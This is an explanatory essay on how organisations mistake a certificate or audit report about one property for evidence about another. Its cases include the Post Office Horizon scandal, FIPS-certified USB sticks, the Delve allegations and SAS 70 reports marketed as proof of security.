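# When Organizations Mistake One Risk Certification for Coverage of Another

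## What does a certificate say, and what does it leave out?

In business and regulation, a certificate is an assessor's written statement that something meets a set of published requirements. It may apply to a factory's quality procedures, a cloud company's security controls, a batch of steel or a welder's skill. Buyers, insurers, regulators and courts rely on certificates because they cannot inspect every supplier themselves.

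Each certificate covers a narrow property, and its reader often wants to know about a different one. A purchasing manager wants to know whether a payroll provider will calculate wages correctly, and the provider sends proof that it controls access to its servers. If the manager files the proof and considers the matter closed, nobody has checked the wage calculations, even though nobody has lied and the auditor may have done excellent work. The wrong-property error is treating an attestation about one property as evidence about another.

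### The vocabulary

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) is a vocabulary standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. It defines an attestation as the issuing of a statement that an object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, process, person, claim or organization. A requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so an attestation does not cover an expectation that the customer holds but nobody wrote down.

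Certification is attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in the object being certified. When a company attests to its own product, ISO calls this a declaration. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

People in business often confuse certification with accreditation, and "ISO 27001 accredited" on a company's website nearly always means "certified". ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone; outside bodies issue the certificates. An accreditation body assesses those certifiers and does not itself assess their clients. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

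Scope, in ISO's dictionary, is the range or characteristics of the objects that an attestation covers. In practice the word has to carry more than that, namely the object, the property, the sites and the period. It helps to break an attestation down further, into six parts, which an ordinary roadworthiness test for a car shows well enough:

- The object is what the assessor examined: this car, with this number plate.
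- The property is the quality in question, here fitness for the road.
- The criteria are the written requirements that stand in for the property, such as a minimum tread depth and a list of lights that must work.
- The evidence is what the assessor looked at, perhaps forty minutes of inspection with the wheels on.
- The period is the time the finding speaks for. The mechanic saw the brakes on one morning in March, whatever the expiry date on the paper.
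- The level of confidence, or assurance level, is how sure the assessor claims to be. Auditors distinguish "reasonable" assurance, which is high but short of certainty, from "limited" assurance, which rests on less work.

It is easy to confuse a property with the criteria used to assess it. Two standards can both concern security but use different criteria, and an assessor checks only the criteria in the standard being applied.

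### One certificate, part by part

The law firm Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the most common international certificate for information security. BARR Certifications (2026) issued the current version on April 2, 2026. It is three pages long, and most readers would stop at the first, which has the firm's name and the standard's number in large type.

The certificate covers much less than the whole law firm. BARR certifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines the firm uses to look after its information. The system covers four IT services (document management, email, remote access and litigation support) at seven listed sites. Four sites are offices, in New York, Washington, Charlotte and London, and three are data centers, in Virginia, New York State and Hampshire, England.

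BARR attests that the management system conforms to the standard. The certificate also states the system's goal, which is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of those services. Roughly, outsiders should not be able to read the data, nobody should be able to alter it improperly, and staff should be able to reach it when they need it. BARR does not attest that the system achieves this goal.

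The criteria are ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and a "statement of applicability", version 10, dated February 18, 2026. In a statement of applicability, an organization lists the possible security controls, marks the ones it applies and justifies leaving out the others. Two firms certified to the same standard can therefore run rather different sets of controls. The certificate cites the statement but doesn't reproduce it, so a reader who wants to know what the auditors checked has to ask the firm for a copy.

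The certificate gives no information about the evidence, such as the number of auditor days, who was interviewed or which records the auditors sampled. Certificates normally omit this. As ISO uses the term, sampling can follow a fixed procedure or the assessor's professional judgment, and the certificate alone doesn't show which BARR used.

The firm first registered in May 2017, and its present certificate expires on May 17, 2029. No auditor in 2026 can have examined the firm's conduct in 2028, but under a condition on the second page, the certificate stays valid only if the firm passes annual surveillance audits.

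BARR states the certificate's limitations but gives no level of confidence. According to the third of its five printed conditions, audits to this standard are not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity or other acts that may lead to a breach, and the certificate should not be read as a guarantee that the firm is immune to one. The fourth condition offers the information "as is" and disclaims all warranties.

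These candid warnings all caution the reader against expecting too much security from a security certificate. None of the five conditions warns against treating the certificate as evidence about another subject, such as the quality of the firm's legal advice or the accuracy of its bills, unless one counts the boilerplate about "fitness for a particular purpose". BARR may not have expected anyone to read the certificate that way.

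### What the familiar labels assess

Seven names appear often in contracts and on company websites. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created to replace an older report that companies had been using for purposes well outside its subject.

| Name | What the assessor judges | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | A service provider's controls that bear on its customers' financial reporting | A US accounting firm |
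| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | A US accounting firm |
| ISAE 3402 | The same subject as SOC 1, under an international standard | An auditor, usually outside the US |
| PCI DSS | Whether a business that handles payment-card data protects it with the controls the card industry requires | A qualified assessor or, for many smaller merchants, the business itself |
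| ISO 9001 | How an organization manages quality | A certification body |
| ISO 27001 | How an organization manages risks to its information | A certification body |
| ISO 42001 | How an organization manages its development or use of AI | A certification body |

SOC reports come in two types, which differ in the evidence they involve and the period they cover. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011) explains that a type I report concerns whether the provider has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. In a type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, says in the firm's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a type II report attests that particular controls operated effectively during a limited window, and was never meant as a security guarantee.

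SOC 2 also has optional parts. One of them, "processing integrity", concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which is close to what the purchasing manager with the payroll problem wanted to know. A provider can leave it out and still hold a SOC 2 report, so the name alone does not show which properties the auditor examined. The full report may be hard to get because, as ISACA notes, the accountants restrict who may use SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, and much of the public sees only a badge.

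The three ISO standards in the table are all management system standards. An auditor checks whether the organization has set objectives, assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, kept records and corrected its mistakes. Product certification instead verifies that a product meets requirements laid down in contracts, regulations or specifications, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until January 2026. For example, a product certifier can take a kettle off the production line and measure it, while a management system auditor reads the manufacturer's procedure for dealing with defective kettles and checks that people follow it.

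Bureau Veritas, a large certification company, tells holders of ISO 9001, ISO 27001 and similar certificates in its guidance, "Your certification mark covers your management system, not your products."

Still, the line between certifying a management system and certifying its products is less clean than the guidance makes it sound, because the purpose of managing quality is to get good products. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* notes that private and public sector buyers often use the certificate to gain confidence in products and services. Their *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* says that a certified food-safety management system should give confidence in a company's *ability* to provide safe food consistently. It does not mean that the company's products are certified, that it will never have to recall one, or that the certifier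 has verified full compliance with the law. An ISO 22000 certificate is therefore some reason to expect safe food, but not a good reason to skip testing it.

### Four ways a certificate can mislead

When a certificate turns out to have been misleading, people tend to say that "the audit failed". That phrase covers at least four different events, which differ in who is at fault and how to fix them.

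The attestation may describe work that nobody did. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, writing as an employee of a client, accused the startup Delve of fabricating attestations on a large scale. Delve, founded in 2023 and valued at $300 million, makes software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the company supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that cooperative audit firms then signed them. According to the post, a public "trust page" listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work.

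The figures behind the accusation come from a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. According to the figures IANS relays, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contain nearly identical boilerplate, and all 259 type II reports have word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, including the same sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies it in *Response to Misleading Claims*, which says that the company issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that its pre-filled minutes and policies are templates for customers to revise. It adds that reports built on the same standard control sets will naturally resemble one another. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik conceded that the company had grown fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms, offered customers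 free re-audits and halted any automation that touched audit workflows. Kaushik also blamed a coordinated cyberattack for the leak and called many of the claims fabricated. The startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory by April 9, 2026, when The Tech published *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*.

The identical wording is limited evidence against the reports, because auditors' opinions follow set forms and a shared typing error shows only a shared template, which Delve admits to. The offer of re-audits is also ambiguous, since a company with frightened customers might make it whether or not the original reports were sound. The matter would be settled if someone established the allegation that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended and that reports marked controls as effective with no evidence of access reviews, logging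 or incident-response tests, because such reports would describe tests nobody ran.

Besides Delve, another recent dispute of this kind concerned an allegedly falsified data center certification. *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million* (Hindustan Times, August 2026) covered the resolution of the false-claims case.

A customer who relied on a fabricated SOC 2 report to judge a supplier's security had at least chosen the right kind of report. The same is true if the auditor was honest but missed something. Suppose an auditor picks 25 names from a list of 400 former employees, finds that the company closed all 25 accounts, and reports that the control works. A thief then uses an account outside the sample that the company left open. The auditor was checking for this kind of failure but missed this instance of it. Sampling makes some misses inevitable, but better or more extensive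 auditing makes them rarer.

Readers also make errors, such as extending an attestation from the object the assessor examined to a larger or neighboring one. The standard example is a set of encrypted USB sticks that SySS, a German security firm, broke into at the end of 2009. Several were certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, and some had "FIPS Edition" in their product names.

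The sticks encrypted their contents with AES, a still unbroken cipher, using a 256-bit key. To open one, the owner typed a password into a Windows program, which checked it and then sent the stick a string of characters that unlocked it. According to the account quoted by Schneier (2010) in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, that string was the same for every password and every stick of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the running program so that it sent the string whatever password was typed.

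The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) administers the standard in the US. Its initial analysis, quoted in Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), placed the flaw in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module NIST had certified. Verbatim, one of the manufacturers, took the same view of its own product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software patches, while Kingston recalled its sticks. The certificates remained valid, at least in the first weeks. On this account, the assessors were right about the module, and buyers assumed that a certified module made a secure stick. Schneier, a well-known writer on security, summed up their reasoning as "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure." He pointed out that the certificate's level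 meant only that the device used certain good algorithms and had some resistance to tampering.

NIST's position can be challenged, though. A stick that unlocks for the same string as every other stick of its type is itself weak, wherever the password check happens. Bruneau (2010), in *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, reported a colleague's view that the fixed content was in fact the internal encryption key, identical on all the devices. If that is right, the flaw extended to the hardware, and it begins to look as if the certification missed a fault. Whether it did depends on where the boundary of the certified module ran, which a shopper could not tell from the words "FIPS Edition" on a package.

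Suppose instead that the certificate had covered the entire stick, including the password program, and that the testers had found no flaw because there was none. A buyer who concluded that the stick would not lose files when its memory wore out would be making the wrong-property error. Even with a genuine certificate, faultless testing and the right object, that conclusion would have no support, because durability was never among the requirements.

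A reader can test for this mistake by assuming that the assessor was honest, made no errors and examined exactly the object the reader cares about, then describing a defect that would still make the reader's conclusion false. If no criterion required the assessor to look for that defect, the reader has taken a certificate for one property as evidence of another.

Suppose the payroll provider's software has a defect: a formula that rounds overtime down. An auditor using only SOC 2's security criteria could see the formula, confirm that only authorized staff can change it, and properly issue a clean report. If the provider had included processing integrity, the auditor would have had a criterion by which to judge the formula, and failing to notice the defect would have counted as missing a fault. Whether the auditor missed a fault therefore depends on the audit's criteria, which are more informative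 than the certificate's label.

A buyer who sees ISO 9001 on a toaster maker's website and concludes that the toaster is electrically safe makes two mistakes. The certificate covers the company's management system rather than the toaster, and ISO 9001 is a standard for managing quality that sets no electrical safety limits.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Policing auditors deters fabrication, larger samples catch more faults, and a clearly drawn boundary helps a reader who might mistake the module for the stick. But even a perfect security audit would leave the overtime formula unchanged.

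The test shows that nobody checked for a property, but not whether the property is likely to be present anyway. Companies that guard their servers carefully may also, on average, calculate wages carefully, but finding that out would take a study of many companies.

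## How did the Post Office come to cite security accreditations as proof of accurate accounts?

The best-documented case of the wrong-property error comes from Britain's state-owned Post Office. For years its executives answered doubts about an accounting system's accuracy by citing audits and security certificates. The High Court later found that the system had produced false shortfalls, and the trial and a public inquiry have made many of the executives' papers public.

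### Horizon and the missing money

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches under contract and often keep a shop on the same premises. In 2000 the Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon in all its branches. ICL, since absorbed into Fujitsu, designed and ran the system. An online version replaced it in 2010.

*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), by the judge who tried the subpostmasters' case, explains how the accounts worked. A branch starts each trading period of four or five weeks in balance, with its cash and stock matching the figures in Horizon. Horizon records every sale, bill payment and delivery of cash, and computes what the branch should hold at the end of the period. The subpostmaster counts what is actually there.

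If the count comes out lower than Horizon's figure, the branch has a shortfall. Somebody may have stolen the money, a clerk may have typed an extra zero, or Horizon may have computed the wrong figure, and nobody can tell which from the size of the gap. Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of branch accounting, later told the public inquiry that when nobody could find an error, the company assumed the subpostmaster had caused the loss, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health*.

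Subpostmasters had to make up the missing cash or accept it as a debt. In an internal report, Ismay (2010) counted 2,303 audit visits to branches in the financial year 2009–10, after which the Post Office suspended 214 people, 199 of them for shortages. It had also taken 230 criminal cases to court since 2005, and the courts had found 169 defendants guilty. Christie (2022), a former IT auditor, writes in *The Post Office IT scandal* that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2013. Many protested their innocence, and many pleaded guilty to fraud in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison. Christie says the prosecutions drove some of them to financial ruin and even suicide.

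### How the claim took shape

Ismay sent his report to the managing director on August 2, 2010, when the press had begun asking about Horizon and Channel 4 was planning a news item. He called it an objective review and concluded that the missing money had been stolen in the branches.

His argument was largely about security. He wrote that Horizon's integrity rested on tamper-proof logs, real-time backups and the absence of "backdoors". To a security specialist, data has integrity if nobody has altered it improperly, but a subpostmaster facing a demand for £20,000 wants to know whether the figure is correct. A tamper-proof log can't establish that, because it preserves whatever the software wrote, including any entry written twice by mistake.

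Ismay mentions ISO 27001 twice in the report. He first lists it among the controls on passwords and physical access, and says that Horizon's security follows such standards and undergoes regular independent audits. This is unobjectionable as a statement about security. He then names two upcoming audits, one for PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, and one for an ISO 27001 certification that was about to extend to all of Fujitsu's service.

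Ismay also knew what a financial audit leaves out. He was a chartered accountant who had spent about 11 years at Ernst & Young, the Post Office's external auditor, according to the transcript in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *11 May 2023* (2023). The firm tested some computer and finance controls, he wrote, but because of the audit's scope and materiality it "would not give a specific opinion on the systems". Materiality is the size an error must reach before it matters to a company's accounts as a whole. On a typical day the Post Office settled £175 million with its clients. Two of the disputed cases in Ismay's report concerned losses of £18,000 and £32,000, which could ruin a subpostmaster but would not affect an opinion on the company's accounts.

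Ismay set out why the Post Office had decided against an independent review of Horizon. He said critics would go on asking "what if", the findings would go out of date whenever Fujitsu upgraded the system, and both Ernst & Young and Deloitte would attach heavy caveats. The Post Office would also have to disclose any investigation in court. Unlike the audits it already had, a review could make the Post Office appear to doubt its own system. Ismay warned that all its criminal prosecutions would then have to halt, and the Court of Appeal might have questions about people already in prison.

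Ismay told the inquiry he had understood his task as listing the reasons for assurance. He had asked the Post Office's IT staff and Fujitsu whether Horizon was reliable, and he agreed that the report should have described their answers as untested. This is his testimony, not a finding of the inquiry, but it is more believable because it is unflattering to him.

The Post Office no longer included the caveat about Ernst & Young when the BBC program *Inside Out* asked whether it refused to allow independent scrutiny of Horizon. It replied that Horizon had always been subject to external scrutiny. It said that Ernst & Young carried out an annual financial systems audit, that another auditor checked the system every year for its PCI accreditation, and that Horizon and its data center were "ISO 27001 accredited", meaning certified. It also cited approvals from HSBC and WorldPay. When the program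 then asked whether it had identified any faults that might explain the shortfalls, the Post Office answered that the integrity of the system was sound.

The BBC's questions are dated November 22 with no year, but the year was almost certainly 2011. The Post Office describes contracts it ended in June and November 2008 as having ended three years earlier, and a Royal Mail paper from December 2011 mentions that the BBC had just proposed an item.

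The answer about scrutiny was literally true, since outsiders did examine Horizon every year. But the BBC was asking because subpostmasters said their figures were wrong, and none of the audits on the list produced an opinion on whether those figures were right. The Post Office went further in its background notes, calling Horizon and the accounting processes around it "absolutely accurate and reliable". In the next item, it cited the system's compliance with the information security standards that banks follow.

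The directors got a similar account. Royal Mail still owned the Post Office in December 2011, when Chris Day, the Post Office's chief financial officer, wrote Royal Mail's *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* (2024) for the group's audit committee. Day reported that Ernst & Young had found weaknesses in the IT controls but had been able to rely on them after extra testing. He also wrote that, because of its controls, the Post Office did not believe that the branch balances were corrupt. Another version of the paper, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published, calls the subpostmasters' challenges "an unrelated matter" to the control problems. That version describes more accurately what the auditor had examined, and it should have stopped anyone from using the auditor's reliance on the controls to answer the subpostmasters.

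Ernst & Young had relied on the controls to form an opinion on the company's accounts. In its *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011), the firm told the Post Office that this work was not primarily directed at discovering weaknesses. In a letter released by the inquiry, Grant (2024), a partner at the firm, warned that nobody should rely on the work to show that no other weaknesses existed.

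### Deloitte's coverage table

The complaints continued, and in August 2013 the Post Office opened a mediation scheme for them. In April 2014 it asked the accounting firm Deloitte to gather and assess the Post Office's evidence that Horizon worked as intended. Deloitte's draft report, dated May 23, was a desktop review, so the firm read documents and interviewed staff but did not test Horizon itself (Deloitte, 2014).

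The Post Office had never drawn up a full list of the risks to Horizon's processing, so Deloitte wrote one with three groups. "System Baseline" risks concerned whether Horizon had worked when first installed and after major changes. "IT Provision" risks concerned the daily running of the system. "System Usage" risks concerned the processing itself, including whether counter transactions reached the central records completely and accurately, and whether subpostmasters could see and approve entries that other people made in their accounts.

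For IT Provision, Deloitte compared three attestations with three areas of risk:

| Attestation | Information security | System operations | Change management |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 (statement of applicability) | Good | Fair | Fair |
| ISAE 3402 report | Good | Good | Good |
| PCI DSS report | Good | Limited | Fair |

All three did well on information security. Deloitte pointed out that most of the assurance covered this area, whereas the allegations and Horizon's past problems suggested that operations and change management were riskier. The errors subpostmasters complained of could occur without a security breach, since a software fault or a badly tested fix could also corrupt a branch's accounts. Deloitte knew of such faults. In one, Horizon had repeated accounting entries from 2010–11 in the accounts for the following two years. In another, moving a discrepancy into a branch's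 suspense account left a mismatch between its receipts and payments.

The gaps result from the standards' purposes. System operations were largely outside the PCI DSS review, and ISO 27001 gives operations and change management less attention than security. Also, the ISO 27001 document that Deloitte had was Fujitsu's own statement of applicability, though Bureau Veritas had independently assessed Fujitsu's compliance.

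ISAE 3402 is the exception and the strongest point in the Post Office's defense, because it concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and Deloitte rated its coverage good throughout. However, Ernst & Young had produced the report only since 2012, and Deloitte's *Board Briefing Document* says that no independent assurance of these IT controls was available for earlier years.

"Good coverage" also meant less than it might seem. Deloitte's detailed mapping matched the risk that programs process data inaccurately or incompletely to ISAE 3402 controls on job scheduling, capacity and incident handling. Such controls help ensure that a program runs when it should and that somebody deals with reported failures, but a program that runs on time and gets the sum wrong could satisfy all of them until someone notices. Ernst & Young reported no material control deficiencies in 2012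 or 2013, around the time the repeated entries were appearing in branch accounts.

The table stops at IT Provision, but most of the risks Deloitte identified were in System Usage, where the firm found no testing or independent assurance. The Post Office had only documentation, mostly written by people involved in running the system and often in response to a particular incident. Deloitte described its content as "rarely evidential".

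No standard on the list required a test of how Horizon processed transactions, and neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu had commissioned one. Regulators require some organizations, such as financial firms, to test their systems end to end, but they did not require this of the Post Office. The records of Horizon's original testing in the 1990s were also gone. Outsiders had therefore examined the branch accounts, the subject of the dispute, less than any other part of the system.

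Apart from a lack of monitoring and some specific concerns, Deloitte found nothing in the documents to suggest that Horizon's design was unsound. But the Post Office had discovered during the review that one of the controls did not work as documented. Fujitsu staff could also post a "balancing transaction" to a branch's books without the subpostmaster's approval, although Fujitsu said that it had done so only once since 2008. Ismay had written in 2010 that there was no back door for forcing corrections into branch accounts.

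Deloitte also cautioned against relying solely on the Audit Store, Horizon's sealed archive of transactions, which the Post Office used as evidence in court. The firm wrote that if Horizon had processed something incorrectly beforehand, the archive would simply preserve the incorrect record.

### What the risk committee read

Chris Aujard, the Post Office's general counsel, summarized the review for its risk and compliance committee in a paper now public as *Project Zebra*. He listed both strengths and areas for attention. One strength he listed was that the three attestations together provided good coverage of information security and fair coverage of information systems and change management.

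This is accurate as an average of Deloitte's table, but it leaves out Deloitte's observation that the areas with only fair coverage were the riskier ones, and it lists the result as a strength. Aujard's table also omits the finding that nobody had independently tested System Usage. A committee member could have concluded that coverage of Horizon was middling to good, when the disputed part of it had no coverage.

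A careful reader of the paper or an earlier version of it could have seen the problem. Opposite the strengths, Aujard wrote in the paper that the attestations might be sufficient for the purposes of their own standards but not for full reliance on Horizon's controls, and that more testing might be needed. The earlier version, the Post Office's *Horizon review by Deloittes*, said more bluntly that the detailed technical controls "may not all be tested" sufficiently.

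Deloitte had recommended that an independent party analyze the seven years of transactions in the Audit Store. Management rejected this, telling the committee that the analysis would be a large exercise of questionable benefit. It agreed to a review of balancing transactions and, if resources allowed, to tests of whether Horizon's controls existed as described, perhaps as part of Ernst & Young's work for ISAE 3402.

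In August 2015, more than a year after Deloitte's draft, the BBC's *Panorama* was preparing a program about the prosecutions. The Post Office's *Statement for Panorama* called Horizon effective and robust and continued, "It is independently audited, meets or exceeds industry accreditations". By then the company had on file a table of what those accreditations covered, so ignorance is a poor excuse for the institution, even if the person who drafted the statement had not read the table.

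### The audits that did bear on accuracy

Some of this assurance was relevant to whether the accounts were accurate. According to a 2012 Post Office briefing, Ernst & Young's annual audit of IT controls covered whether the right people had authorized and tested software changes, whether only authorized people could access the data, and whether programs ran as planned. An untested change can introduce an accounting error, and a user with too much access can alter a ledger, so the strength of these controls has some bearing on whether to trust Horizon's figures.

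Ernst & Young's 2010–11 audit, the first of the online system, made ten observations and rated four of them high risk. Those four concerned the Post Office's oversight of Fujitsu, the separation of duties between people who wrote changes and people who released them, the approval and testing of changes, and privileged access. A year later Ernst & Young made seven observations, none of them high risk, though it still raised privileged access. When the Post Office told the BBC about the annual audit, it did not mention that the latest one had gone badly.

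Royal Mail's internal auditors came closer to testing whether Horizon's accounts were accurate. In late 2011 they set out to establish whether "suitable internal controls operate" over Horizon's transactions, according to the scope statement released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). According to the Post Office's *Review of Key System Controls in Horizon*, they judged the data flows inside the online system effective, noted minor weaknesses in manual checks and found no evidence of material discrepancies. This is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's statement that it found no testing of System Usage. Perhaps Deloitte never received the review, or decided that the auditors had not tested Horizon's own processing. Either way, the Post Office had an audit that at least addressed transactions, but in its public statements it preferred to cite the security standards.

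### What the High Court found

In December 2019 Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He found that the original version was "not remotely robust", and that the online version that followed was of questionable robustness and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. The version in use since 2017 was far better, as the experts on both sides agreed.

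The Post Office's expert had disagreed. Worden (2018), in *Expert Report of Dr Robert Worden*, called Horizon "a very robust system" compared with others he had worked on, and described 18 kinds of safeguard that Fujitsu had applied effectively. By the end of the trial, he accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser preferred the evidence of the subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, who had found considerably more.

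Fraser also dealt at length with "audit data", which here means Horizon's full record of events rather than auditors' reports, and includes the keys people pressed in the branch. The experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult this record before deciding how to handle discrepancies. It used management reports instead, partly because Fujitsu charged for retrieving audit data above a quota. Fraser called audit data the best evidence available and saw no justification for not consulting it in a serious dispute.

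One source of those management reports was a system called Credence. In Lepton in October 2012, Credence showed a subpostmaster as having reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant, and a Fujitsu engineer who checked the audit data found that he was right. In March 2011, Ernst & Young had found that developers could release uncontrolled changes to Credence and that some users could alter reports without any request, test or approval. The Post Office offered Ernst & Young's yearly visits as reassurance, but the auditor had already given it a specific reason to distrust some of the figures it was using against subpostmasters.

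Whether Ernst & Young did its own job properly is a separate issue. The government said in an undated answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*, that the audit regulator knew of possible questions about the firm's work and was monitoring the case.

### Did the certificates cause the harm?

By August 2010 the Post Office had taken 230 criminal cases to court in five years, and Ismay was still listing PCI DSS and the full ISO 27001 certification as future audits. Those certificates therefore cannot have persuaded anyone to bring those cases. According to Ismay, the Post Office won in court by keeping attention on Horizon's transaction logs.

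The Post Office also believed its accounts were accurate before it looked for support. Ismay wrote that the only point of an independent review would be to give other people the confidence that the Post Office already had. This suggests that executives mainly used the attestations to defend a position they had taken for other reasons, including that open doubt would endanger past and current prosecutions.

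The accreditations may still have prolonged the harm. Because of them, the Post Office could answer a question about independent scrutiny with a list of respectable names, when it should have said that no outsider had given an opinion on the branch figures. Had the audit committee been told this in December 2011, it might have ordered a test while prosecutions were still going on. But the Post Office had turned down a review the year before because it might affect court cases, and that reason would have been just as strong without the accreditations.

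Christie puts much of the blame on internal audit, which had the power to investigate Horizon but failed to respond to clear warning signs for two decades. On that view, the missing test was the fault of the internal auditors, whose job was to ask for it, and the certificates only made its absence harder to notice. The events of 2014 fit this reading fairly well. Deloitte had told the Post Office what nobody had tested and how to test it. Management declined to analyze the old transactions, citing the size of the job and its doubtful benefit, not the certificates.

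## When have security reports and financial reports been mistaken for each other?

The Post Office cited security standards when people asked about its accounts. In the same years, American software companies made the reverse mistake by offering a report on accounting controls to customers who worried about security.

### SAS 70, the financial report that buyers took for a security report

The SAS 70 report took its name from Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants adopted in the early 1990s. If a payroll company has 500 corporate clients, its figures end up in 500 sets of accounts, and the clients' auditors can't all inspect its systems. Under SAS 70, such a company hired one auditor to examine its controls and write a report they could rely on.

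The provider's management decided which controls the auditor would examine. ISACA explains that the standard forbade auditors from choosing the controls, so if management overlooked an important one, nobody tested it. The provider also wrote its own objectives, and the auditor judged whether the controls suited them and, in a type II audit, whether the controls worked. A provider could therefore pass by setting low objectives. In an interview that TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* reproduced in 2006, the security consultant Robert Aanerud said that management could decide it was content with bad access control, and the auditor would then have to make sure that access control was at least bad.

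Demand for SAS 70 audits grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on financial reporting. According to the magazine CFO, the act identified SAS 70 as one way for a company to get assurance about a provider's controls, and most firms added the audit to their checklists for providers. Providers then began to advertise it. NetSuite, which sells financial software over the internet, said on its website that its SAS 70 "certification" meant customer data was "always backed up and safely stored". Dan Schroeder, an auditor who chaired an AICPA technology committee, objected that no auditor uses words like "always", and that auditors expressly make no promises about the future in their SAS 70 opinion letters. NetSuite changed the text soon after the magazine asked about it.

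Buyers encouraged this. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Don't Believe the (SAS 70) Hype*, the head of a scholarship-management company said that clients had asked whether her data center was SAS 70-compliant, so she looked for one that was. She thought the clients' IT departments wanted to be able to tell their executives they had the report, and she didn't think they were confused about its worth. Some of the apparent confusion about SAS 70 was therefore probably box-ticking by people who knew better.

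The AICPA, which wrote SAS 70, never claimed that the standard covered security. "It isn't a measure of security, it's a measure of financial controls," said the AICPA's Judith Sherinsky in the article that TaoSecurity quoted. She recommended another AICPA product, SysTrust, which had criteria for security. In 2010, an AICPA vice president told CFO that few American providers had taken up that kind of attestation since it became available in 2003. Buyers who wanted a security report could have asked for one all along, but they kept asking for SAS 70.

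In 2010 the research firm Gartner published a report titled "SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy Compliance". Jay Heiser, one of the report's two analysts, said that vendors who called themselves "SAS 70 certified" were showing "either ignorance or deception". According to Heiser, a type II report proved only that the provider was effectively performing the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate. Enterprise Systems Journal reported that Gartner conceded the assurance for those controls was very high.

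The auditor Chris Schellman, whose company SAS 70 Solutions sold these audits, replied in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion*. He accepted Gartner's main finding, which he thought every specialist already knew. He objected to press coverage that blamed the standard, when Gartner had blamed the people who misused it. Customers had also misread a passage listing other standards that companies might adopt if they needed proof of security. They were writing to providers to ask which "controls standard" their SAS 70 audit was based on, although SAS 70 had no fixed list of controls and did not need one from another standard.

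Schellman regarded that flexibility as the standard's strength, because a provider could fit the audit to its own business and its clients' needs. He has a point, since ISACA notes that some SAS 70 audits did examine controls unrelated to financial reporting, and a customer who read one of those reports could have learned something about security. But the flexibility also meant that a customer could tell almost nothing about an audit's contents from its name, because two providers could each advertise a clean SAS 70 audit with no tested controls in common.

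Auditors also profited from the misuse. Schroeder told CFO that he often got requests for SAS 70 reports on matters the reports weren't meant to cover. Even makers of human-resources software that had no effect on customers' accounts sometimes got one, and he thought the auditors who agreed might be failing their professional duties. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called auditors "complicit to an extent".

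### Did splitting the report end the confusion?

The AICPA replaced SAS 70 for reports from June 15, 2011, and divided its uses among three reports. SOC 1 kept the original subject, financial reporting. Management still selects the controls, but it must first identify the risks to its customers' financial reporting and then choose controls that reduce them. It must also sign a written assertion that goes into the report. SOC 2 covers security and the related subjects for which companies had been misusing SAS 70. SOC 3 covers the same subjects as SOC 2 but omits the detailed description of the system. Providers may publish SOC 3 reports, whereas companies had been improperly posting SAS 70 reports on their websites as a seal of approval.

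This fixed much of the problem, because a buyer who asks a cloud company for its SOC 2 report is now at least asking for a document about security. Loose wording persisted, however. Consensys, which makes software for cryptocurrency users, announced that it had received "SOC2 type one and two certifications" for three of its products, although a SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, not a certificate. This error is smaller than NetSuite's, because Consensys was at least describing security reports as evidence of security.

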